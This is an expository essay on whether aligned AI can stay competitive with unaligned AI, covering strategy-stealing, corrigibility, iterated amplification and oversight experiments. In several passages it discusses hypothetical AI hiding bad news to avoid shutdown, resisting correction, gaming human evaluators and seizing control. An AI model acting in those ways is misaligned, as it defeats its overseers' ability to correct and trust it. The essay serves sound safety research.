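# Can aligned AI systems remain competitive with unaligned systems in multipolar settings?

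## What it means for aligned AI to compete

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that plan, trade, negotiate and write software with little supervision may soon act for many owners at once. Some of these systems will work for people. Others may pursue goals that nobody chose, because developers cannot yet control a system's goals very precisely and can miss their own mistakes. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems try to do what people want, worry about what happens when both kinds operate in the same markets and conflicts. If working for people is a handicap, the systems that do so will lose ground, and so will the people they work for.

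Suppose two freight companies, Alder and Birch, are each run entirely by an AI system, and the two systems are equally good at pricing, routing and lobbying. The companies start with the same ships and the same cash, and differ only in what happens to the profits. Alder's AI works for human shareholders, who can spend the money as they like. Birch's AI keeps the money for a purpose that no group of people would endorse, such as covering as much land as possible with paperclips. This difference gives Birch no obvious edge in freight, since Alder can apparently do whatever Birch does to win a contract. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed this intuition into what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption.

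Along with money, Alder's shareholders gain ships, contracts, political access and know-how, and they can decide later how to use all of it. Such open-ended resources and power are called *flexible influence*. If Birch grows faster, Alder can fall behind in flexible influence even while its shareholders get richer every year.

### The terms

Alder's AI is *aligned* in the narrow sense defined in Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which means it tries to do what the people it works for want. This definition covers motives, not knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples because they think their employer likes them is aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. An aligned system can misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or even build an unaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one.

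So alignment doesn't guarantee success. An unskilled aligned AI will lose to a skilful *unaligned* one, meaning a system like Birch's whose goals no group of people would endorse, but we would learn little about alignment from that defeat. A fair comparison holds skill and starting resources fixed, as in the example of the two companies, and measures how much of a disadvantage alignment itself creates.

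A setting is *multipolar* when many actors hold power and none can dictate to the rest. In a unipolar outcome, one system shapes the future alone. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on which of the two to expect, argue that the multipolar outcome is probably safer. They suppose that each new power-seeking AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system defeats all others, there is only a ten per cent chance that it shares those values. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may also keep some say as members of a coalition, much as small states do in international politics. They concede, however, that a long war between AI systems could ruin people who had no part in it.

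Their thought experiment depends on the undefended assumption that the friendly tenth stays a tenth. If aligned systems lose share to the others year after year, a multipolar start only postpones the bad outcome. The comparison between Alder and Birch is meant to examine whether aligned systems would lose share.

The last term, *corrigible*, describes a system that accepts and assists correction, retraining and shutdown by the people in charge. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to change it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. When it modifies itself or builds other systems, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

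These conditions run against the grain of most goals. An AI that maximises freight profits expects less profit if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Soares and colleagues showed in a small model why a reward for obedience does not easily fix the problem. Give the AI a payoff *c* for shutting down when someone presses the button. Suppose that it can interfere beforehand, say by hiding bad news from the board, which makes a press less likely by a probability *δ* and costs *χ* in lost profit. Let *v* be what it earns if it interferes and nobody presses, and *p* the chance that nobody would have pressed anyway. Interfering pays whenever

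*δ*(*v* − *c*) > *pχ*.

If *c* is too low, the AI hides the news, and if it is too high, the AI has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. In this example, setting *c* to the most the AI could earn with the button unpressed removes both incentives. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their conditions in general.

A corrigible system could be safe but too weak to compete. Systems that optimise only for the next moment, for example, often accept correction but plan poorly. A more recent method, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal had the AI refused all updates, which removes the incentive to refuse them. It produced corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and, through prompts, in language models. According to the accompanying proof, the resulting goals perform as well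 as any corrigible goal can, but this does not guarantee that a system with those goals could match a rival that is free to resist its owners.

Christiano uses the word more broadly. In Christiano (2017), also titled *Corrigibility*, such a system should, among other things, keep people informed, help them make better decisions, and help them "acquire resources and remain in effective control of them." On this reading, a corrigible AI is supposed to compete. Alder's AI would fail its shareholders if it did nothing but stay ready to be shut down while Birch bought the ports.

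### Three requirements for an alignment method

In 2017 Christiano set out three properties that he wanted from any method of aligning AI: it should be secure, competitive and scalable.

*Secure* means that the method works even in the worst circumstances, as if an adversary had chosen them. Plenty of software works until somebody attacks it, and people usually discover which software is vulnerable by trial and error. Christiano thinks this is a poor way to do alignment research, partly because AI may develop too fast for it and partly because the world contains real attackers. He asks that AI systems never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while people physically control the hardware and the training, though the systems may fail in other ways.

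An aligned system is *competitive* if it is about as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any method. Safety alone is easy to achieve. As Christiano remarks, one can avoid building a dangerous AI by building a spreadsheet instead, but that gives up what the AI could do. His more exact standard is that the extra resources needed for alignment grow sublinearly, so that their share of the total shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful. An alignment method that always took a few per cent of the total would not meet this standard.

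*Scalable* means that the method keeps working as the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. A hand-written reward function may work for a weak system but fail for a strong one, which will find ways to score well without doing what the engineer intended. Scalability also affects the previous requirement, because if safety researchers have to invent a new method for each generation of AI, developers must either wait for it or go ahead without it.

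Christiano gives two reasons for insisting on competitiveness. First, it is fairly easy to see that a method forbids some useful technique, but very hard to predict how much will be lost as a result ten years on, so a researcher who allows "some" loss can easily talk himself into a large one. Second, a company or country that accepts a slower but safer AI can be overtaken by a less careful one, unless everybody agrees to make that sacrifice. Christiano expects societies to be able and willing to give up something for safety, but the more they have to give up, the harder it becomes to reach agreement.

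This is why Christiano treats unaligned AI as a benchmark. He takes a particular design, asks how it would go wrong, and then looks for a safe variant that performs nearly as well. In 2018 he described one such design, based on AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program. One part learns to predict what will happen after each action, and another learns to predict how people would score the predicted results. A search procedure then looks for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted score. With powerful enough networks, this system could plausibly outcompete people by a wide margin, and Christiano thinks it would be dangerous in at least two ways. It could learn to make the world *look* good on the screens that people are scoring. Training could also leave it with a goal that had merely coincided with high scores so far. The further a safe variant falls short of such a system,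 the stronger the pressure on everyone to abandon safe variants and accept the risk of unsafe ones.

All three requirements are demanding, perhaps more than the problem requires. A method nobody can prove secure might still never fail in practice. Christiano answers that nobody has yet found a fundamental obstacle, and that if there is one, understanding it would help people prepare. This is reasonable, but it assumes that research will eventually settle the matter, and researchers could spend years without finding either a method or an obstacle. For the present question, how far aligned AI falls short of being competitive matters more than whether it fully meets the requirement, because a small shortfall may be survivable, depending on what the competition rewards.

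### Performance, cost and date

Competition can reward different things. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates three meanings that alignment researchers gave the word "competitive". A system is *performance-competitive* if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its best rival. It is *cost-competitive* if it is no more expensive to build and run. It is *date-competitive* if it arrives before its rivals or not much later.

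A system can do well on two of these tests and still lose because of the third. In Kokotajlo's example, AI reaches a threshold beyond which one system improves itself fast enough to give its owners control over everyone else. A project that finishes 100 days after its rival then loses, even if its AI is twice as capable and costs half as much. If Alder's owners spend those 100 days checking that their AI is aligned, Birch will already be in control when they finish.

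Timing hardly matters in some other scenarios. If the world economy speeds up gradually over decades and fills with billions of AI agents, with no single actor holding most of the power, the designs with the best mix of performance and cost will spread, and a delay of 100 days will make almost no difference. If instead a few powerful factions spend ten years manoeuvring against each other through propaganda and shifting alliances, the quality of a faction's AI advisers will matter far more than their price. An AI that deliberately avoids having large effects on the world might do well enough in the gradual economy but be useless to a head of state in such a contest, because useful advice there has to have large effects.

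Kokotajlo offers these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, and calls his judgements of particular safety proposals "hot takes", but the distinction does not depend on the scenarios or the judgements. A claim that aligned AI can or cannot compete is incomplete unless it specifies in which respect and over what period.

### Labour, values and the things people value

People will almost certainly lose one kind of competition, the competition for jobs. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that once technology is advanced enough, biological human labour will be "wildly uncompetitive" for nearly every job. He dismisses the reply that everyone will still want human priests and poets, because it assumes that the people who want them will still be able to pay.

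Some economists are more hopeful. Tyler Cowen has argued that smart machines will keep complementing people, so that a doctor, for example, becomes more of a coach and confidant to wealthy patients. This may hold during a long transition, but it seems less likely to hold afterward, because once a machine can do everything a worker does, the worker can hardly earn more than the machine costs to run.

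Human values can keep shaping the economy long after AI has replaced human workers, as long as those values direct the AI's work. Carlsmith distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to watch over their children at night, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. The parents don't need to be able to fight off a burglar themselves. Similarly, Alder may have no human workers. The AI supplies the labour, the shareholders' values direct it, and the profits go to whatever the shareholders care about.

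Carlsmith himself calls this picture weird, and it is demanding, because someone has to make an AI run a company according to human values when no human can follow the company's direction in detail. The difficulty of aiming an AI at what people want is one source of the alignment tax, meaning the total disadvantage of an aligned system relative to its unaligned counterpart. Carlsmith points to a second source, the content of the values, which would remain even if engineers solved the first problem completely. If Alder's shareholders refuse to win contracts by bribery and Birch's AI is willing to bribe, Alder may lose business even though its AI understands and obeys its owners perfectly.

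### Where the worry comes from

Much of the economic thinking on this question comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on multipolar scenarios. Bostrom considers a world with little regulation and strong property rights, in which cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly. Wages fall to roughly the price of the substitutes, possibly below what a person needs to live. Capital, which now includes the AI systems, earns all the income, and people who own some capital become very rich. People then depend on what they own, as Alder's shareholders do, and on being able to keep it.

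A bleaker argument is that competition changes what the competitors are like. If new digital workers can draw on a common pool of resources, those that copy themselves most will come to dominate, and their numbers will grow until resources run short. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson explored a hypercompetitive economy of this general kind in which the workers are software copies of human brains. Bostrom calls the worst version a "Disneyland without children", a dazzling economy with nobody in it to enjoy anything. Kokotajlo drew on both to suggest that if competition eliminates art, leisure and philosophy because they are unprofitable, it should also favour an unaligned AI that cuts ethical corners over an aligned one that will not.

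Kokotajlo saw two reasons for doubt. The gains from cutting corners may be small, in which case they matter only where competition on cost and performance is extremely intense. Small gains also take time to add up, so the contest may end before they make a difference. But alignment takes time too, and a contest that ends too early favors whoever skipped it. He tentatively hoped that the contest would last long enough for alignment but end before the gains from cutting corners added up.

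In late 2026, several developers are near the front of the field, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. How much safety this competition provides depends on how fast a leader could act. In the basic model that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose, the first system to become powerful enough shuts out the second whenever the gap between them is longer than the time the first needs to prepare an attack. Having more developers shortens the gaps, but it also means that more people can independently decide how much to spend on alignment.

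## The strategy-stealing argument

Suppose that people with aligned AI control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1 per cent. We can divide the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, the hundred competitors differ only in their goals, so each should expect a hundredth of all influence, and the people together should expect 99 per cent.

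Christiano (2019) gave the argument in this form in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. It builds on a theorem by the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, about how large a share of power a group of players can guarantee itself.

### Taylor's theorem

Taylor's model is a game in which each of *n* players submits one action. The result also depends on a fact about the world, *X*, which the players may not know. Player *i* receives a share *s*ᵢ(*X*, *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ) of whatever is at stake, where *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the players' actions. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to one:

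*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ = 1.

A game with such a fixed total is *unit-sum*. It is also *symmetric* if a player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who that player is, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

Players may form a coalition and choose their actions jointly, and the choice may be random. The coalition's *policy* gives the probability of each combination of actions. Taylor proved that a coalition containing at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above one, can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* whatever *X* is, provided it knows the other players' policies.

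An example with *k* = 100 players, 99 human groups and one AI, illustrates the proof. Each group independently draws a random action, using the same probabilities as the AI. By symmetry, all 100 players have the same expected share. Since the shares add up to one, each player expects 1/100, and the 99 groups together expect 99/100. Against a rival coalition with several members, the larger coalition divides into teams of the rival's size, and each team uses the rival's policy.

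Each group copies the odds with which the AI chooses its move, rather than the move itself. Suppose that profits in shipping depend on whether a canal stays open, and that Birch's AI, which has studied the canal, sends its fleet through it with a probability of 80 per cent and around the cape otherwise. Alder's AI has no information about the canal, but it has Birch's odds and chooses its own route at random with the same odds. Alder then benefits from Birch's research. If Birch has misjudged the canal, both companies are equally likely to suffer for it, and neither can expect to gain on the other. This is what Taylor was looking for, a way for AI systems that serve people to stay competitive without good initial guesses about the world.

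Taylor also considered spies. A small coalition may infiltrate a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that depends on a secret shared by the whole majority would be risky. In this proof, only members of the same team need to share a secret, and each team is no larger than the rival coalition, which must also guard against spies.

A coalition with less than half the players gets no useful guarantee. To show this, Taylor describes a game in which each player picks one of *k* options and those who picked the most popular option split everything. A majority can secretly agree on an option chosen at random, so each outsider has only a 1/*k* chance of picking it too. With a thousand options, the outsiders together expect at most a thousandth of the total. If unaligned systems held the majority, they could use the same strategy to shut people out.

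Even a majority can fall short of its proportional share. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players can be limited to half of the total. In a small example, five players each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays a dollar, and the others divide the money. Two partners who choose different colours always win money from the other three: three dollars if the three all choose the same colour and fifty cents if they split. When the payoffs are converted into shares that add up to one, the three players, who make up 60 per cent of the group, get half at best. This agrees with the theorem, which guarantees a coalition of that size only one half because 60 per cent is less than two thirds.

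Applying the theorem to the real world takes several premises:

- **Fixed total.** Whatever one side gains, the others lose, and the contest itself destroys little.
- **Symmetry.** Equal resources and equal methods bring equal results, whoever uses them.
- **Access.** People's AI systems can find and carry out methods as good as the rival's.
- **Usefulness.** These methods yield influence that people can later turn to their own ends.
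- **Head start.** People with aligned AI begin with most of the resources and put them into the contest.

The 99 groups don't have to agree, because as long as total influence is fixed, a conflict between two human groups only moves influence from one to the other. But the 99 per cent is an expected value, so it is also consistent with a 99 per cent chance that humans get all the influence and a 1 per cent chance that they get none.

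Taylor saw a major problem with copying a rival. The best way to gain resources depends on an agent's situation. Copying Birch's decision to buy the port next door would not help a company on another continent. An "action" in the model therefore has to mean a general way of turning an agent's own situation into resources, and Taylor did not know how to extract that from another agent's behaviour.

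### Why a matching strategy might exist

Christiano assumes that for every strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence must be flexible because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run, whereas a paperclip maximiser's goal is already fixed.

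Christiano's case for a roughly fixed total starts from the claim that the long-run outcome depends on which outcomes are possible and how much influence each set of preferences has. He thinks present actions hardly affect what is possible, since that depends mostly on distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring in more resources, but human decisions shift the date by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. Extinction aside, people today can therefore mainly change how influence is divided among preferences. He also expects that groups will eventually collect the gains available to them, because everyone would prefer to do so. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that this amounts to assuming that coordination is easy in the long run, when it could well be hard. Christiano had himself mentioned bargaining failures as a reason for doubt, and this is one of the weaker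 steps in his case.

The case for symmetry is strongest for plain accumulation, since an aligned AI can earn money the same way an unaligned one does. Alliances are harder to copy. Suppose Birch gives good terms only to firms that share its goal. Alder can do the same, and it will gain at least as much if at least as many firms share its own goal. If fewer do, Alder will have fewer allies and gain less. So a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but the reverse isn't always true.

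Some advantages may be impossible to copy one by one. Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure rules that allow manoeuvres that favour only one set of values. The disadvantaged side might then have to act together to set up a different parliament, and he isn't sure even that would be enough. He admits he has no clean argument for the strategy-stealing assumption, but treats it as a plausible default. He looks for ways it could fail and would drop it if he found enough of them.

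The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about board games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win. The first player could then put a mark anywhere, pretend to be the second player and use the same strategy. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The word "stealing" is misleading because neither player learns what the strategy would have been or takes it from the other.

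Christiano likewise claims that a matching strategy exists. Dai worried that an unaligned AI might follow a plan that people's AI could not observe or understand. Christiano replied that he imagines the aligned AI using the same procedure its rival used to find the plan, and learning the same facts about how to gain influence, without watching the rival at all. If Birch's AI works out from tariff data that a certain port will boom, Alder's AI can work it out from the same data.

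Dai then asked how Alder's AI could use the same planning procedure as Birch's, since Birch's AI plans towards a definite final goal and Alder's has none. Christiano answered that, under the assumption, good plans for shaping the long run can be translated into good plans for acquiring flexible influence. Even an AI that understood nothing about its owners could look for a plan that would help with many different long-term goals. Dai doubted that it could do this while also deferring to people who don't understand the plan. Whether it could depends on what corrigibility requires.

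Copying a rival's actual moves may be foolish. For example, once Birch owns the only deep-water port on a coast, Alder gains little by buying a shallow one. People may also have better options than matching their rival. In response to Christiano's essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah remarked that a human bloc with 99 per cent of the resources could coordinate to shut the unaligned AI down.

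### One AI serving many goals

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger turned strategy-stealing into a formal property of the way developers train AI. He starts from a measure of how well a system pursues a goal. List all the available actions, rank them by how well they serve the goal *U*, and pick one at random from the best fraction *q*. The smaller *q* is, the better the pick will be on average. For a trained model *M*, let *q*\* be the fraction at which such random picking does as well as *M*. The model's optimisation power, in bits, is then

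opt_U(*M*) = −log₂ *q*\*.

A model that does as well as a random pick from the best 1/1024 of actions has 10 bits, and one that only matches a random pick from the best quarter has 2. The measure uses ranks rather than raw scores, so it puts easy and difficult goals on the same scale.

Now let train(*U*) be the model that a training procedure produces for the goal *U*, and let *Y* be the set of goals that people might want to give it. Hubinger calls the procedure compatible with strategy-stealing if the standard deviation of

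opt_U(train(*U*)), taken over all *U* in *Y*,

is small. Suppose that a developer trains three models by the same method, one for profit, one for punctual deliveries and one for the welfare of port towns, and that they reach 10, 6 and 2 bits. The standard deviation is about 3.3 bits, and the method strongly favours profit. If all three had reached 6 bits, it would be zero.

An AI can fail this test while trying to do what its owner wants. Hubinger imagines a chief executive of Google who wants both to make money and to improve the world. His AI obeys him but is much better at making money. The executive might give it a great deal of power to increase profits without noticing the harm to the other things he values, or he might have little choice because competitors have similar systems.

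The definition's results depend on how one weights the possible actions before ranking them, and Hubinger suggests giving simple policies more weight. The definition also breaks down for goals on which all the best actions tie. And since it measures only evenness across goals, a procedure that produced equally weak models for every goal would pass, so passing would not show that its models could compete with a stronger system.

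Before Hubinger proposed this definition, he acknowledged, in response to Dai, that he was switching between two meanings of strategy-stealing. The first is about whether an AI can match the strategies of all the other agents in the world, as in the contest between Alder and Birch. The second, which the definition makes precise, is about whether copies of a single AI, each serving different values, would advance some of those values better than others. Hubinger expects most highly capable early systems to be near copies of one another, in which case the two questions have much the same answer.

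Either can occur without the other, though. If every company, hospital and charity ran the same model, and it were better at raising profits than at anything else, money-making would crowd out other aims even if no AI were unaligned. Alder's AI could also serve all human goals equally well and still be weaker than Birch's.

### Eleven ways it could fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The table gives his view of how serious each one is or, for persuasion and bargaining, what the danger depends on.

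| | What could go wrong | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People can build capable AI but cannot align it | The most important failure |
| 2 | Each generation's values give way to those of the next | The most obvious failure in history, but not a great worry |
| 3 | Institutions pursue aims of their own, and some aims are easier to build institutions around | A real problem, less pressing than AI alignment |
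| 4 | Aligned AI has to keep fragile humans alive | Storing people and reviving them later would work, but most would hate it |
| 5 | Rivals manipulate the people whom aligned AI serves | Depends on how much isolation people would accept |
| 6 | Some values are easier to argue for than others | Depends on how far people stay open to outside persuasion |
| 7 | Bargaining favours some values, for example through threats | Depends on how bargaining turns out, which is hard to predict |
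| 8 | Reckless groups gamble with everyone's survival | Not a big deal, since extinction is easier to cause on purpose than by accident |
| 9 | Agents with simple goals coordinate more easily | Coordination should improve for everyone in the long run |
| 10 | Human actions may matter through simulations | Probably minor, with no obvious failure |
| 11 | People want other things besides long-run influence | A one-time advantage for the AI |

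In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden sorted these varied failures by what goes wrong. In the first group, some goals are intrinsically easier to gain influence for because they are easier to check, coordinate around or build institutions for. Other failures arise because the total value at stake in the real world is not fixed, so a party can threaten to destroy value or leave others to do the work of keeping everyone safe. The rest arise because people also want to stay alive, keep in touch with one another and enjoy the present. Roughly, these groups violate the assumptions of symmetry, a fixed total and people putting their resources into the contest, respectively.

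Readers of the essay were mostly sceptical. A poll attached to it asked for the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. The median of the 23 answers was 28 per cent, and only four were above 50. The group was small and self-selected, and the question was vague, but the result suggests that even people interested enough to vote were mostly unwilling to rely on the assumption.

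The strategy-stealing assumption can fail through value drift over generations without anybody minding very much. Christiano asks what a sixteenth-century noble could have done to shape the present. A noble with very specific wishes about the future had hardly any way to act on them, because his descendants would grow up wanting other things. Such nobles lost nearly all their influence over the long run, however rich they were. If a noble instead thought that later generations would be wiser and should get what they wanted, he only had to help civilisation avoid doing anything rash.

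Christiano worries about this kind of drift perhaps a tenth as much as about other kinds. His own values came from many generations that each gave way to the next, so he is inclined to give way to his successors, who may also understand more than he does. He finds it far less clear when AI deserves that sort of sympathy. He also thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within sixty years, after which handing over to a new generation would be optional. He worries more about stranger changes, such as genetic engineering that substantially alters what people want. The assumption still fails for the noble with specific wishes. Christiano has reasons to accept the noble's defeat, but someone more attached to present-day values may not share them.

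The entry on simulations is more speculative. Other civilisations might run detailed simulations of worlds like this one, and this could be one of them. If so, some of people's influence may come from how their choices affect the simulation's results rather than from the resources they collect. Christiano sees no particular reason to think this would put aligned AI at a disadvantage, and he doubts that it accounts for much of humanity's influence. The possibility matters mainly because a count of material resources could miss some sources of influence.

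### An assumption or a goal

In a comment on Christiano's essay, Dai objected mainly to the word "assumption". He argued that in practice people treat the claim as something to make true, by fixing whatever would put aligned AI at a disadvantage, rather than as a premise to draw conclusions from. This research plan makes sense only if the claim isn't too hard to make true and matching an unaligned AI's influence would get people most of what they really want. Otherwise, they might do better to seek a decisive lead and prevent anyone from building unaligned AI, or to get the world's governments to coordinate on preventing it.

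Christiano replied that he had meant an assumption in the ordinary sense, a premise granted for the sake of argument. Someone might defend an alignment method by showing that it leads to an acceptable outcome if strategy-stealing holds. He agreed that the goal of making the premise true deserved a better name of its own. Dai then pointed out that even this use conflates having a fair share of influence with reaching an acceptable outcome.

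Dai suspected that aligned AI could win its share of resources but miss the best opportunities if it focused on the race and left large decisions for later, because some decisions can't wait. On one theory, civilisations that never meet can still bargain by predicting how the others reason, and a party that thinks for too long before committing may get a worse deal. Finnveden answered that only some kinds of thinking should weaken an AI's bargaining position. Working out how to cool computers better teaches an AI almost nothing about distant bargaining partners, so people could compete over hardware and put off the rest.

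Shah's concern was more practical. He agreed that if people had solved alignment, held 99 per cent of the resources and weren't fighting among themselves, they would probably keep at least that share, but he was less sure how they would get there. He usually worried about scenarios in which developers fail to solve alignment and deploy their systems anyway, and in those he expected unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. He could see the 99-to-1 case arising if AI improved gradually and developers mostly solved alignment, with a few unaligned systems appearing by accident or through malice. The argument is therefore most useful if the world is already most of the way to safety; otherwise, Taylor's example of the most popular option favours unaligned AI.

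### Competition that harms everyone and competition that picks winners

Alder can match Birch perfectly and still do badly. Suppose each company has $50 million, and a port authority will divide $100 million of business between them in proportion to what each spends on lobbying. If both try to maximise their own money, each spends $25 million, wins half the business, and finishes with $75 million. If neither had lobbied and the authority had split the business evenly, each would have finished with $100 million.

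Carlsmith, in his talk on whether goodness can compete, distinguishes this kind of loss, which everyone shares, from failures of the strategy-stealing assumption. The same loss occurs in an arms race, where two countries pile up weapons out of fear of each other, although both would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Since both lose, both have a reason to agree to stop. Such agreements are hard to enforce, but Carlsmith hopes better technology will make it easier to commit to them.

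Agreement is a much weaker remedy when the competition favours one side's values. If bribes win contracts and only Birch will pay them, Birch has no reason to sign a ban. The extreme case is a rival with what Carlsmith calls locust-like values, which wants growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. A deal to avoid waste offers such a rival nothing, because it values the consumption that others consider wasteful.

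The usual answer is to restrict the competition by preventing such values from arising, or at least from becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this, but he finds it frightening because anyone with enough power to suppress dangerous competitors can also suppress harmless ones. Milder cases need less restriction. For example, a majority that dislikes bribery can outlaw it without Birch's consent, as long as it still has enough power to enforce the law.

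A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that the assumption could fail in either direction, since some bad values also put their holders at a disadvantage. Carlsmith granted that his argument was a little unfair, because it lets him choose the rival from all possible value systems, and it would be astonishing if none of them had an edge over good values. But a rival that nobody builds does no harm, so Alder's shareholders need to know which advantages their actual competitors have and how quickly those advantages add up.

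## AI that gathers resources while people stay in charge

Alder's shareholders need an AI that is corrigible in Christiano's broad sense if they are to stay competitive with Birch. Such an AI gathers flexible influence for them while keeping them safe, informed and in charge. In *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano's research agenda*, Jessica Taylor described the plan as maximising influence first and fulfilling values later, though she called this description a caricature.

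The AI could instead work out the shareholders' values at the start and maximise those. Christiano thinks this is much worse than having the AI do what its user wants, which may simply mean getting into a good position and asking the user later. An AI with a slightly wrong estimate of the shareholders' values would have a reason to resist when they tried to correct it.

### Act-based agents

Christiano's building block is the *act-based agent*, an AI that considers what its overseer wants from it now and has no distant goal of its own. An approval-directed agent, for example, takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest. An imitation learner does what the overseer would tell it to do. A narrow value learner learns the overseer's immediate aims, such as arranging a meeting for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone.

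Such an agent turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it off, so it doesn't need the finely balanced shutdown payoff that Soares and colleagues studied. In his 2017 essay on corrigibility, Christiano argues that an AI needs only a rough model of people to predict that they don't want it to lie to them. A rough model is also enough to predict that the overseer wants a better one, so the agent should help improve itself and build successors that do the same. He calls the set of starting points from which errors shrink in this way a "broad basin of attraction".

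Christiano concedes that an AI could learn corrigible behaviour in training and still fail in unfamiliar situations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the idea of corrigibility to AI research, worries that a principle that looks safe in a weak system might produce extreme behaviour once a much smarter system reconsiders it. Christiano doubts that the AI would treat corrigibility as a principle to reconsider, because he expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons.

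The larger problem for Alder is that an agent that does only what its overseer would approve of is limited by the overseer's foresight. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, points out that approval-direction puts a stand-in for the supervisor inside the AI's own planning, and the stand-in lacks whatever knowledge the supervisor lacks. An AI inventing a new technology may consider plans that involve concepts its supervisor has never heard of, and the stand-in can't score them. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a related method called MONA, which David Lindner explained on the podcast AXRP (2025). The AI optimises over a short horizon while the overseer who approves its steps looks further ahead, so the method still relies on the overseer's foresight.

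Christiano's solution is to strengthen the overseer. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an AI, Arthur, that makes billions of small decisions each second, and its overseer, Hugh. If Arthur acts as Hugh would advise after thinking about each decision in depth, the system can be much smarter than Hugh. Hugh's hypothetical advice could also draw on powerful computers, hindsight, many assistants and Arthur itself. Christiano expected that, in most situations, approval-direction would capture the benefits of pursuing a goal directly.

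### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training procedure called *iterated amplification*:

1. A person, *H*, receives a hard question, such as whether Alder should lease a certain port.
2. *H* splits it into easier questions, such as what dredging would cost and which shipping lines would call there, and gives each one to a copy of the current AI, *X*.
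3. *H* combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. *X* trains to predict the whole team's answer directly, without splitting the question.
5. *H* starts again, with copies of the improved *X* as assistants.

At first *X* answers at random, so *H* is effectively working alone, and *X* learns to copy *H*'s simplest answers. *H* can then build on these to answer slightly harder questions, which *X* learns next. To save *H*'s time, a second model learns how *H* splits questions and combines replies, and it produces the examples that *X* trains on.

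Under ideal conditions, *X* improves very quickly. If every question splits into ten subquestions and *X* always learns to match its team exactly, the first trained *X* is as good as one person. The second is as good as a person with ten such assistants, or 11 people. The third is as good as 111 people, and the fourth is as good as 1,111. Each is still a single model, because training discards the hierarchy.

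Christiano had two reasons to think this could keep pace with unaligned training. First, *X* learns by ordinary machine learning and differs only in the source of its training signal, so whatever improves Birch's AI should also improve Alder's. Second, human abilities don't limit the system, because the overseer gets stronger along with it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano said that by the end of training a superintelligent system, the human's role would be "kind of minimal". Copies of the AI would do most of the overseeing, and people would remain in charge only if every round had preserved the AI's alignment.

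Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. *X* learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. *X* needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. The doubling applies only to training, and the finished model takes no more computation to run. A permanent doubling would fail Christiano's standard of competitiveness.

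In these experiments, *H* was a hand-coded program rather than a person, so they don't show whether people can split up real problems. They also don't establish the central assumption that several copies of an AI, with some human guidance, can keep outperforming a single copy.

Yudkowsky doubted that the parts of the scheme could work together. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he wrote that Christiano could answer each objection separately, but in ways that seemed to make other difficulties worse. Byrnes thinks that systems built this way would never become powerful enough to matter much. A commenter replied that GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved an open mathematics problem, so arguments of this kind may also rule out things that AI has already done. The example is evidence that systems that start out by imitating people can become more capable than Byrnes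 expects, but it is little evidence about whether an overseer could keep such a system aligned.

### What the oversight experiments found

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the methods that researchers had not yet evaluated on realistic tasks, so the evidence about it is mostly indirect.

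*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which splitting up tasks and delegating the parts helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Alder's shareholders could have the same problem if they split a proposed deal into questions about price, tides and tariffs, since none of those questions covers whether the AI is steering them.

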